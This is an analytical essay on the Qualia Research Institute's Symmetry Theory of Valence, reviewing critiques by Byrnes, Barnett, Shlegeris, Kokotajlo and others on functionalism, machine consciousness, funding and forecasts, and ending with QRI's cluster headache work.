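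The second part of the book covers IIT. Taylor thought Johnson explained it well, including its problems. One problem, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found, is that IIT's formula would rate a simple mathematical network as far more conscious than a human brain. Johnson considered IIT inadequate but worth building on, and Taylor did not think it was worth building on.

She was most positive about the third part, in which Johnson lists eight problems that a theory of consciousness must solve. They include where one mind ends and another begins, how to get from particles to the scale of thought, and what kind of mathematical space experiences belong to. She agreed that solving them was probably necessary and might be enough. She also found it plausible that every experience has a mathematical representation, and thought it worth considering that valence is a definite quantity. She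 objected that Johnson moved straight to valence without solving the eight problems. Byrnes encountered the same omission when he asked for a definition of symmetry, which depends on the unsolved problem of what kind of mathematical space experiences belong to.

Taylor typed "NO PLEASE STOP" in her notes when she reached the chapter on symmetry. Johnson's clues included theories in which the brain prefers simplicity or tries to avoid surprise. Taylor values interesting experiences, which seem closer to complexity than simplicity. She also mentioned the "dark room problem", in which a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room for ever.

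In his defence of STV on Qualia Computing, Gómez Emilsson separates harmony from the avoidance of surprise. This gives STV an answer to the dark room problem, since a dull room need not be blissful. But if avoiding surprise is not what makes experiences feel good, theories about surprise no longer offer much evidence that symmetry does.

Taylor also objected that Johnson moved too quickly from the importance of symmetry in physics to its importance in experience. She thought this would tend to imply that highly symmetrical objects, such as uniform rocks, are happy. STV does not imply that, because it is about the symmetry of experiences and does not apply to a rock that has none. But she was right that the argument skipped steps, since symmetry could be fundamental to physics and correspond to some other feature of experience, or to none.

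Taylor's remaining worry was what would happen if people used the theory to decide what to create. Johnson had noted in his book that maximising symmetry makes IIT's measure of consciousness fall very rapidly, and Taylor thought this suggested that perfectly symmetrical minds might be barely conscious. One of STV's defenders on LessWrong accepted that the most consonant experiences lose information. Johnson replied to Taylor that his book did not propose filling the universe with pleasure, and that he had since moved from hedonic utilitarianism, which judges actions by the pleasure and suffering they cause, to virtue ethics. This answers the moral objection well, because STV could be right about what feels good even if feeling good is not all that matters.

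### Keeping the predictions without the qualia

Byrnes eventually declined to argue further about the nature of consciousness. He thought he could explain why people *say* they have experiences with certain properties, but guessed that QRI's defenders would think this missed the point. Matthew Barnett had spelled out a similar disagreement in the 2019 thread with Shlegeris.

Barnett is an illusionist, which means he thinks we can explain why people believe in qualia without supposing that qualia exist as people conceive them. He compared QRI's theory to a rival of Einstein's special relativity that made the same predictions but also assumed an invisible "ether" filling space. Physicists kept the predictions and dropped the ether. Barnett said that if QRI made successful predictions about the brain, he would keep the mathematics and drop the qualia. He also said he did not consider QRI's work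 crank philosophy, because Johnson cared about debate and scientific standards.

Johnson agreed that a sceptic could use QRI's predictions in this way, but said the sceptic could not copy the "generator", the way of thinking that had produced them. Barnett replied that a mathematical framework without qualia would make the same predictions, so it would itself be the generator.

The history of astronomy offers some support to both Johnson and Barnett. Johannes Kepler published his third law of planetary motion in 1619, in a book that also described the planets' musical harmonies. His belief in cosmic harmony helped him keep searching, and later astronomers used the law without the harmonies. Taking qualia seriously might likewise help QRI find something that an illusionist would miss but could still use afterwards. So Johnson could be right about discovery and Barnett about what the discovery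 proves. But Kepler's law matched the planets' observed motions, while QRI had not yet confirmed a prediction of its own that could show its way of thinking was unusually productive.

### Functionalism and a bag of popcorn

Johnson told Barnett that he had made his philosophical case in an earlier essay, which he had also posted on the EA Forum. *Against Functionalism* (Johnson 2017) criticised the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering in the far future. Its main target was Brian Tomasik, one of the group's founders. Tomasik is a functionalist, meaning that he defines mental states by what they do, whatever they are made of. He also thinks "consciousness" is a vague word like "life", and that it is partly up to us where to draw its boundaries.

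Johnson argued that this leaves people with no way to settle disagreements about who can suffer. Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also sees the mind as computation, was confident that they are not conscious. If no fact settles the question, neither of them can be mistaken, and the problem will get worse when people disagree about machines. Kaj Sotala, who worked at the institute but did not share Tomasik's view, replied that functionalism does not have to be vague. If scientists worked out exactly what role suffering plays in the mind, that role would be an objective test for it. Unlike Tomasik, who was happy with functionalism, Sotala agreed that it was unsatisfactory, but he called it the "least wrong" option so far.

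Johnson's other main argument was that there is no objective way to tell which computation a physical system is carrying out, so we can never use a theory based on computation to determine for certain who is suffering. He gave the example of someone shaking a bag of popcorn, who could in principle match each movement of the popcorn to a step in a computer simulation of torture. If suffering is computation, it is unclear whether that person has tortured anyone.

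The commenter AlexMennen replied that in such a case the calculation would come entirely from the matching. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would also have given the right answer for 4 and 5, but a list that matches one shake of the popcorn to one calculation does not specify what would have happened with different numbers. Tomasik pointed to a philosophical paper that uses this kind of requirement to rule out nearly all the computations someone could otherwise read into an object. A great many remain, so the problem does not disappear. Johnson called the approach useful but doubted that it would work for something as messy as a brain.

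The popcorn argument is therefore much weaker than Johnson suggested, though functionalists still need to explain which computations count. The complaint about disagreements is a fair criticism of Tomasik's version of functionalism, but it does not favor STV, which cannot settle them yet either. To find out whether a hen is suffering, QRI would first have to know whether the hen has experiences and which mathematical object represents them.

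### Can a computer feel anything?

QRI holds that today's digital computers cannot be conscious, whatever software they run. In its view, an experience is a single physical whole, while a computer is made of many separate switches that only the program ties together. Johnson was more cautious on the EA Forum, where he wrote that a program on an ordinary computer probably had only "small & merely fragmentary qualia".

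Johnson was replying to a commenter who had imagined a program that smiles, seeks rewards, avoids injuries and takes painkillers. Its designer could change the symmetry of its internal states without changing its behaviour, so symmetry seemed to have little to do with what we normally call pleasure and pain. Johnson answered that evolution usually keeps behaviour and valence closely linked, but neither directly causes the other. This is hard to reconcile with his account of evolution. Natural selection can only favour things that have effects, so if pleasantness had none, there would be no reason for food to be pleasant and injuries to hurt. Johnson can avoid this problem by saying that symmetry itself affects what the brain does, but then he needs the mechanism that Byrnes asked for.

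Functionalists object to the idea that the material matters. A computer that perfectly simulated the brain of someone in pain would go through the same steps as that person and also say that it was in pain. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear why anyone should trust the person. Johnson answered in *Principia Qualia* that evolution has kept our reports roughly in line with our experiences, and that nothing guarantees this in a machine. But evolution could not have favored a brain with real feelings over one that behaved in exactly the same way without them.

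Functionalists also face difficult cases, and Johnson borrowed several from Aaronson in his 2017 essay. In one, a computer runs an encrypted simulation of a brain, and the only key is in another galaxy, so the computer seems to everyone nearby to be shuffling random digits. Functionalists have to say whether the simulated brain is conscious, and both answers are uncomfortable for them.

STV does not depend on how this dispute ends. Johnson has said that the framework in his book would allow experience to consist of computation under certain conditions. A functionalist could then believe pleasure is symmetry in the structure of a computation. Someone who is sure computers feel nothing could still think symmetry has nothing to do with pleasure.

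## Did the institute deserve effective altruists' trust and money?

Few potential donors could evaluate a theory of brain harmonics, so many judged the people who proposed it. Shlegeris did this openly in 2019, when he called QRI's work "crank philosophy" and said he doubted the institute's judgement as well as its theory.

He thought brains probably produce pleasantness through many complicated mechanisms that wouldn't look simple in a scan. Even if symmetry did correlate with pleasure in humans, he would have considered that an odd fact about humans rather than a law about minds.

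Shlegeris doubted QRI's judgement partly because Johnson was so confident in STV. Johnson had written that it had roughly an 80% chance of being true and that, if true, "it will change the world". Shlegeris also recognised a pattern in which people interested in psychedelic drugs and consciousness invent simple theories that convince only themselves. He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that STV would not "usher in a new science and era of emotional well-being", as Johnson hoped. But he admitted that QRI's staff knew much more neuroscience than he did, and that Scott Alexander's kind words about their research made him hesitate.

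Johnson replied that people could dismiss Shlegeris's own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in the same way, and that many probably had. He asked what exactly looked wrong, and expected QRI to gain obvious marks of legitimacy "within a short number of years". Shlegeris agreed that MIRI looked odd from outside and said this should make newcomers sceptical. He had come round to it because its arguments convinced him and people he respected. He thought that "most things that look crankish are crankish", and that QRI showed somewhat worse signs than MIRI had in 2008.

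That rule is a sensible way to decide what to read first, but it can't show that a particular theory is false. Johnson was a little unfair in calling the criticism simple pattern-matching, since Shlegeris had given a reason for doubting that valence is simple. Johnson also said the 80% was "a bit glib", but his more detailed figures still came to 76%.

The point about psychedelics is harder to settle, because QRI treats unusual states as some of its best evidence. In its 2021 strategy post, QRI compared ignoring them to refusing to look through Galileo's telescope. But other astronomers could point a telescope at Jupiter and check whether they saw the same moons. In the comments on *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, Holly Elmore asked whether a drug trip was real evidence, since psychedelics might just make people fond of certain shapes and give them a feeling of insight. A reader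 who had followed QRI for years conceded that stoned people's deep insights tend to be nonsense, but still preferred researchers who knew how strange experience can get.

### The bet that nobody made

By Johnson's figures, the bet favored QRI, since an 80% chance of winning $10,000 and a 20% chance of losing it yields an average gain of $6,000. Nobody took the bet in the thread. Shlegeris said he had not made the effort to work out terms, and it is hard to say when a "new era of emotional well-being" would have arrived or failed to arrive.

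Johnson welcomed public bets on QRI's predictions as long as they took little time away from research. Shlegeris wanted to bet against the whole theory but did not know enough neuroscience to tell whether a given prediction would come true for unrelated reasons. He said he would bet alongside a neuroscientist he trusted who thought the predictions unlikely.

A moderator from Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked QRI for a list of predictions. QRI already had some questions there, but another commenter pointed out that they had little bearing on its theory, since they were about things like whether regulators would license certain drugs for certain conditions. This commenter preferred one of Johnson's newer predictions, that the brain's low-frequency harmonics would have less energy after trauma and more during therapy with drugs such as MDMA. That prediction was clear and fairly distinctive,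 but testing it would have required a lot of brain imaging that nobody seemed likely to do soon.

Johnson said QRI had also looked for someone in the community to write a hostile review of its work. The only person it both trusted and thought qualified was Alexander, who was not available.

### Better uses for the money

By January 2021 QRI had spent about $125,000 since its founding in 2018, or $62,500 a year. This paid for one full-time engineer, a part-time colleague, interns, equipment, software and travel. Later that year, Johnson said he had just drawn his first pay after nearly five years. QRI wanted $1.5 million for two years, or $750,000 a year, about twelve times its earlier rate of spending.

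Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher concerned about advanced AI, told QRI that its project sounded exciting but that he didn't see why it should be a priority. QRI had argued that people trying to reduce suffering need a precise definition of it. Kokotajlo answered that these people have no precise definition of "the world" or "trying" either. He imagined someone in 1939 proposing to help the Allies by founding an institute to define "war" and measure how much they were winning. Such an institute would do no harm, he argued, but keeping atom bombs from the Axis would matter far more.

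One reader objected that people in 1939 understood war well enough to act, while nobody understands suffering that well. Kokotajlo had the opposite intuition. Doctors can treat a kidney stone without a theory of pain, so effective altruists don't have to wait for QRI to finish its work before they act. A definition of suffering would help more with choices that require comparisons, such as whether to spend money on caged hens or on people with depression.

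Kokotajlo saw AI as the equivalent of the atom bomb and expected it to transform the world within a few decades. If that went badly, he argued, research on valence would make little difference, and if it went well, people could do it afterwards with AI's help. Johnson replied that the order might matter, because the best futures might depend on understanding consciousness before AI passed certain thresholds.

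Kokotajlo had once believed something similar. He had worried that an AI with the wrong theory of consciousness might kill everyone while trying to help them by copying their minds into computers. He had since decided that researchers should make AI good at philosophy, because they were unlikely to solve ancient problems themselves in a decade or two. Another reader had turned down a PhD place in consciousness and meditation for similar reasons, but still suspected that AI's designers would do better if they understood more philosophy. Kokotajlo agreed that QRI could help in this way, though he thought other work was more urgent.

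A commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's argument counts against nearly everything except AI safety. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, since he was 80 to 90% confident that AI was the most important issue. He made exceptions for a few projects, including ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people if harvests fail worldwide, because he saw at least a 1% chance of such a failure before AI changed everything. He also gave a 40% chance that, after talking to QRI's staff, he would think QRI better than ALLFED, and said he was criticising QRI's argument more than QRI itself.

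Michael Plant's objection was closer to QRI's own subject, because he too wants to measure happiness. Economists and psychologists already do this by asking people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and Plant's institute uses these ratings to compare, for example, cash transfers with psychotherapy. He said that if he insisted on brain scans first, he would be "waiting some time". He also saw nothing wrong with defining suffering as feeling bad overall.

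Johnson replied that a brain measure would supplement surveys, for instance by detecting nerve pain that is hard to diagnose or distress that is hard to put into words. He told Hoskin that asking people is usually much better than scanning them, which concedes most of Plant's point about adults. QRI's defenders instead raised the cases of newborns, whales and ants, and pointed out that astronomers have learned the masses of distant stars without weighing them.

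A valence meter would be most valuable for such minds, but it would also be hardest to check on them. Although the project aims to go beyond surveys, researchers would have to calibrate the meter by asking people how they feel, then assume that it works the same way in a very different nervous system.

Hoskin asked whether effective altruists would reduce more suffering by improving living conditions in poor countries or by giving people in rich ones neurofeedback at over $500 an hour. In neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a live measurement of it. Her own laboratory was developing fMRI neurofeedback for depression. Johnson said the question was "above my pay grade", but suggested that some treatments might heal trauma more or less permanently, and that lessons from them could help people who were never scanned.

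The price per hour is a stronger objection to a treatment than to research, because a discovery costs the same however many people use it. But QRI still needed a way to turn a discovery into something affordable. Johnson talked about wearable devices, but Hoskin pointed out that moving even a millimetre in an fMRI scanner damages the data. Johnson agreed that fMRI was a poor basis for consumer technology and said QRI was looking at new headsets and ultrasound.

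### The argument for a long shot

QRI hoped its research would produce a better measure of well-being, lead to treatments for chronic pain and mental illness, help decide what values to give an advanced AI, and make drugs such as MDMA and ketamine work at lower, less toxic doses.

The commenter "valence", who had no connection to QRI, defended it by appealing to "hits-based giving", in which donors accept many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. Valence argued that effective altruists were being too cautious if they never spent "a million or two on something that turns out to be nonsense". Another commenter replied that keeping the movement honest and rigorous mattered much more.

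Suppose QRI's $1.5 million had a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. To match an ordinary good donation, success would have to be worth a thousand times as much, or $1.5 billion. A treatment that relieved severe pain or depression in millions of people could be worth that, so the argument for donating despite the low odds is not absurd. But the same argument would justify funding anyone who promises enough, so donors need some reason to think the chance is one in a thousand rather than one in a million.

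QRI had chosen to work outside universities because it thought academic pressures left too little room for new approaches. It therefore lacked the usual credentials, but it could name collaborators and advisers. It had arranged to work with data from psychedelic studies at King's College London, Imperial College London and the Czech National Institute of Mental Health, and with researchers from Harvard Medical School on recordings of jhana. Its advisers included Robin Carhart-Harris, who led Imperial's psychedelic research, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. These ties show that serious people found QRI worth talking to, but people can share data or give advice without believing STV.

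Donors could, however, have given less than $1.5 million. They could have paid for one well-designed test of the kind Hoskin described and made further money depend on the result. They could also have separately funded QRI's plans to release brain-imaging software and build neurotechnology, since both might be useful even if the theory were false.

### Readers who liked the mission

QRI had many friendly readers. In *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast about AI alignment, Johnson said he wanted to do for consciousness research what chemistry had done for alchemy. Gómez Emilsson argued that if experience is the source of value, finding out which experiences are possible and how good they feel is an ethical priority. The host, Lucas Perry, interviewed them sympathetically and at length,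 but he also presented the functionalists' case and warned that experience might only seem unified.

In the 2021 discussion of the primer, a reader called Seb described himself as a "big fan of QRI's mission" and thought it "weird but fascinating" to look for links between symmetry and valence in brain scans. But the announcement that suffering *is* disharmony reminded him of Time Cube, a notorious crank website, though he knew from QRI's other work that the comparison was unfair. He said he would worry about donating if QRI set out to prove STV rather than test it, and asked what it would try next if the theory failed. Johnson said failure would surprise him but be "merely a new interesting chapter" for research on qualia.

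Alexander was QRI's best-known sympathiser. In January 2021 he suggested that journalists write about QRI, which he said was doing "absolutely picture-perfect mad science". QRI listed him as an adviser that month, so he was not a complete outsider when he later commented on it. But he also questioned Gómez Emilsson at a Berkeley meetup that summer, according to Qualia Computing, about how literally QRI took STV and about possible counterexamples.

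Alexander returned to the Qualia Research Institute's theory on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 27 October 2022 and 7 November 2025. The first post, *Nick Cammarata on Jhana*, is about a meditator at OpenAI who could enter jhana, a state he found far better than sex, yet often forgot that it was an option. Most theories of reward have trouble explaining why such a great pleasure creates so little craving. Alexander said this was one reason he was still interested in QRI's theory despite "some strong objections". Most neuroscientists start with ordinary behaviour and hope to explain jhana eventually, whereas QRI starts with jhana and works back. He expected QRI's approach to be shakier, "but somebody should be trying it".

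This is a good argument for studying jhana, and it doesn't depend on the symmetry theory. Alexander was defending a research strategy, so people who cite his interest as support for the theory are claiming more than he did.

In the second post, Astral Codex Ten's *In What Sense Is Life Suffering?*, Alexander relayed a Buddhist-inspired idea that feelings work like temperature. Cold is only a lack of heat, and on this view joy is only a lack of suffering, with nirvana as absolute zero. Alexander called it a "short hop" from there to STV, which he summarised as saying that unpleasantness follows irregularity in brain activity. The two ideas are further apart than that suggests, because on the temperature model the most irregular state should be the worst, while QRI links irregularity, as in white noise, to feeling nothing much.

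### Forecasts and headaches

During the 2021 argument, Linchuan Zhang, who posts on the EA Forum as Linch, wrote four forecasting questions so that people could bet on their disagreements. Johnson gave his own answers.

| Question | Date | Johnson's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will a neuroscience paper by Johnson or Gómez Emilsson have more than 100 citations? | End of 2026 | Possible, depending on QRI's direction |
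| Will academics have cited work on STV by QRI and its affiliates more than 3,000 times? | End of 2031 | Unlikely |
| Will QRI exist and have a budget above $250,000 a year? | 2031 | Likely |
| Will Luke Muehlhauser say that STV is substantively true? | 2031 | Unlikely, with high confidence |

Zhang chose Muehlhauser because he was a respected effective altruist who had no tie to QRI and had thought about related questions. Zhang based the figure of 3,000 citations on the free energy principle, a well-known theory of the brain whose main paper had almost 5,000, expecting STV to be about as important if it were true. Johnson thought that endorsements from distinguished scientists, or devices inspired by the theory, would be better signs of success, and said that by some measures QRI already had them. Zhang agreed that citations were a rough guide, but had wanted questions whose answers would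 show whether STV was true, and a useful device might not show that.

None of the dates has passed yet, but Johnson's last answer suggests that he expected either the evidence for STV or its acceptance to take much longer than he had implied in 2019. Muehlhauser might never comment on STV, whatever he thinks of it. But if the theory was as testable and as likely to be true as Johnson had said, ten years should be long enough for good evidence to reach a well-informed outsider.

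QRI has since broadened its work. *Reverse Engineering DMT Phenomenology with Non-Linear Optics*, its programme for an event about the psychedelic drug DMT, lists Gómez Emilsson as president and director of research and outlines plans for 2026 that include a retreat and more mathematical modelling of consciousness. In December 2025 Alexander linked to QRI's video about the Oscilleditor, a tool for reproducing the visual effects of psychedelics.

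He has given more space to QRI's work on cluster headaches, which may be the most painful condition known. Alfredo Parra of QRI argues that the usual pain scale understates how bad they are. Patients almost always rate them 10 out of 10. If each extra point doubled the pain, for example, a 10 would be 32 times as bad as a 5, rather than twice as bad. A rare condition could then account for a substantial share of the world's suffering.

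According to Alexander, psilocybin and DMT seem to treat these headaches very effectively, sometimes in doses too small to cause hallucinations. In 2025 QRI announced a spin-off, ClusterFree, which published an open letter and is pressing governments to research the drugs so that patients might get them as medicine.

This is much closer to what Plant and Hoskin had asked for. It starts from patients' own reports, even if Parra questions how to read the numbers, and it aims at a treatment that needs no scanner. It also doesn't depend on STV, since researchers can test whether psilocybin stops a cluster headache by giving some patients the drug and others a placebo, then asking how much it hurts.
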